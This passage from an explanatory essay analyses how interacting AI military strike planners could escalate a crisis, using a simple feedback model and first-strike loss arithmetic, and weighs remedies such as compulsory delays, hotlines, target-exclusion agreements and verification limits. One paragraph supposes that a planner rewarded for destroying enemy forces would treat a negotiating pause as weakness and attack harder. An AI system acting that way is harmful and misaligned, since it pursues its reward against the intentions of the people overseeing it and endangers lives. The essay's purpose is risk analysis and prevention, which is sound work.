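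With *a* at 1.2 and *b* at 0.8, the product is 0.96 and the alarm slowly fades. If B's developers then raise *b* to 0.9, which is still a milder reaction than A's, the product is 1.08 and any alarm grows. Neither country could calculate this from its own settings alone. Testing its planner against a scripted enemy wouldn't reveal it either, because a script doesn't respond to the planner's reactions.

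Rising readiness can then lead to an attack. Suppose each planner assigns a loss of 50 points to being attacked first, 20 to striking first and zero to peace. Striking first has the lower expected loss once a planner puts the chance of being attacked above 40%, and the other side's readiness raises that estimate. An attack may therefore happen even though both countries prefer peace and both planners calculated correctly from the information they had. Laird describes this pressure to strike first as one way autonomous weapons could make a crisis unstable.

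Human staffs can fall into the same spiral, as the mobilisations of July 1914 showed. Software changes the time available to get out of it. At a product of 1.08, an alarm grows tenfold in about 30 rounds, which is five minutes at ten seconds a round and more than a day at an hour a round.

Laird also worries about how the fighting would stop. If one side eases its attacks to make room for talks, a machine built to exploit every opportunity may treat the pause as a weakness and attack harder. Rewarding a planner for destroying enemy forces would encourage this, since a less active enemy is easier to hit and the reward doesn't account for negotiations.

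Automation could also calm a crisis. Lin-Greenberg cites a proposal by Mahnken, Sharp and Kim that surveillance drones can prevent wars by showing each side what the other is doing. Better sensors could reduce false alarms, and a planner whose forward model included the enemy's reaction might score restraint highest. These possibilities are as untested as the dangers. The two-planner example is an inference from simple mathematics, and no public experiment seems to have paired two strike planners in a crisis.

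### Delays, hotlines and agreements

The simplest protection is a compulsory delay. A military could require an hour between a planner's first recommendation to attack and any launch, with an exception for intercepting incoming weapons. The delay is a small disadvantage when a strike takes 12 hours to prepare. It gives people time to check the report that started the alarm, but it helps only if they use the hour for that.

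A delay is hardest to accept for a state that thinks it could lose its forces within the hour. Spreading forces out, so that no single attack could destroy them, would make waiting safer. The state can adopt both measures without anyone's agreement. But its rival can't see the delay, so it has no reason to be less afraid, and a commander could cancel the delay by changing the settings. In RAND's game, players tried to show resolve by changing how autonomous their systems were, but that is also hard for a rival to see because a ship looks the same from outside in either mode.

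Communication channels let one side tell the other that a drone has malfunctioned or that a pause is deliberate. The United States and the Soviet Union set up a hotline in 1963 after the Cuban missile crisis. A channel works only if somebody answers it in time and has the authority to stop the machines. If an exchange can escalate in five minutes, a phone call may come too late, so hotlines and delays work better together. The receiver also has to judge whether the message is true, since an attacker could falsely report a malfunction to gain time.

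States could also agree not to attack certain kinds of target, such as nuclear command systems or the warning radars that serve them. A planner can reliably follow a fixed list of forbidden targets, and a breach would usually be visible afterwards. But each side would have to reveal which systems it shares with its nuclear forces, and it may want to hide that. A state might also put ordinary drone controllers inside a protected site. The agreement would therefore be easier to keep for a few isolated sites than for a whole communications network.

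Broader agreements would have to cover software, which is hard to inspect. According to the Sasakawa Peace Foundation's account, many autonomous systems use civilian technology or have no physical form, which makes them much harder to control than nuclear weapons. Satellites can count missile silos, but the rule that keeps a planner from attacking may be a few lines of code that a programmer could change after the inspectors leave. Inspectors could confirm that a particular computer runs an agreed version on a particular day, but not what runs on computers they have never seen. A state that handed over its planner for inspection would also help its rival search for weaknesses in it.

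Even if UN talks on lethal autonomous weapons succeeded, they would leave much of this untouched. NDTV reported that Secretary-General António Guterres has called for a ban on these weapons. A ban would not cover AI planners, because they are not weapons, but two of them could still drive a crisis if the people approving their advice rarely refused it. In November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. This statement of principle covers the worst outcome but provides for no inspections.

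Agreements about what machines do are easier to check than agreements about how they decide. CNAS and others have looked to the 1972 US–Soviet agreement on incidents at sea as a model. It set rules for how ships and aircraft behaved near each other and gave the two navies a regular way to discuss violations. A similar agreement could keep armed drones a fixed distance from the other side's ships or border. Radar on either side could detect a crossing but could not show whether it resulted from an order, a fault or a decision by the drone's software, so the two sides would still need to talk before their planners responded.
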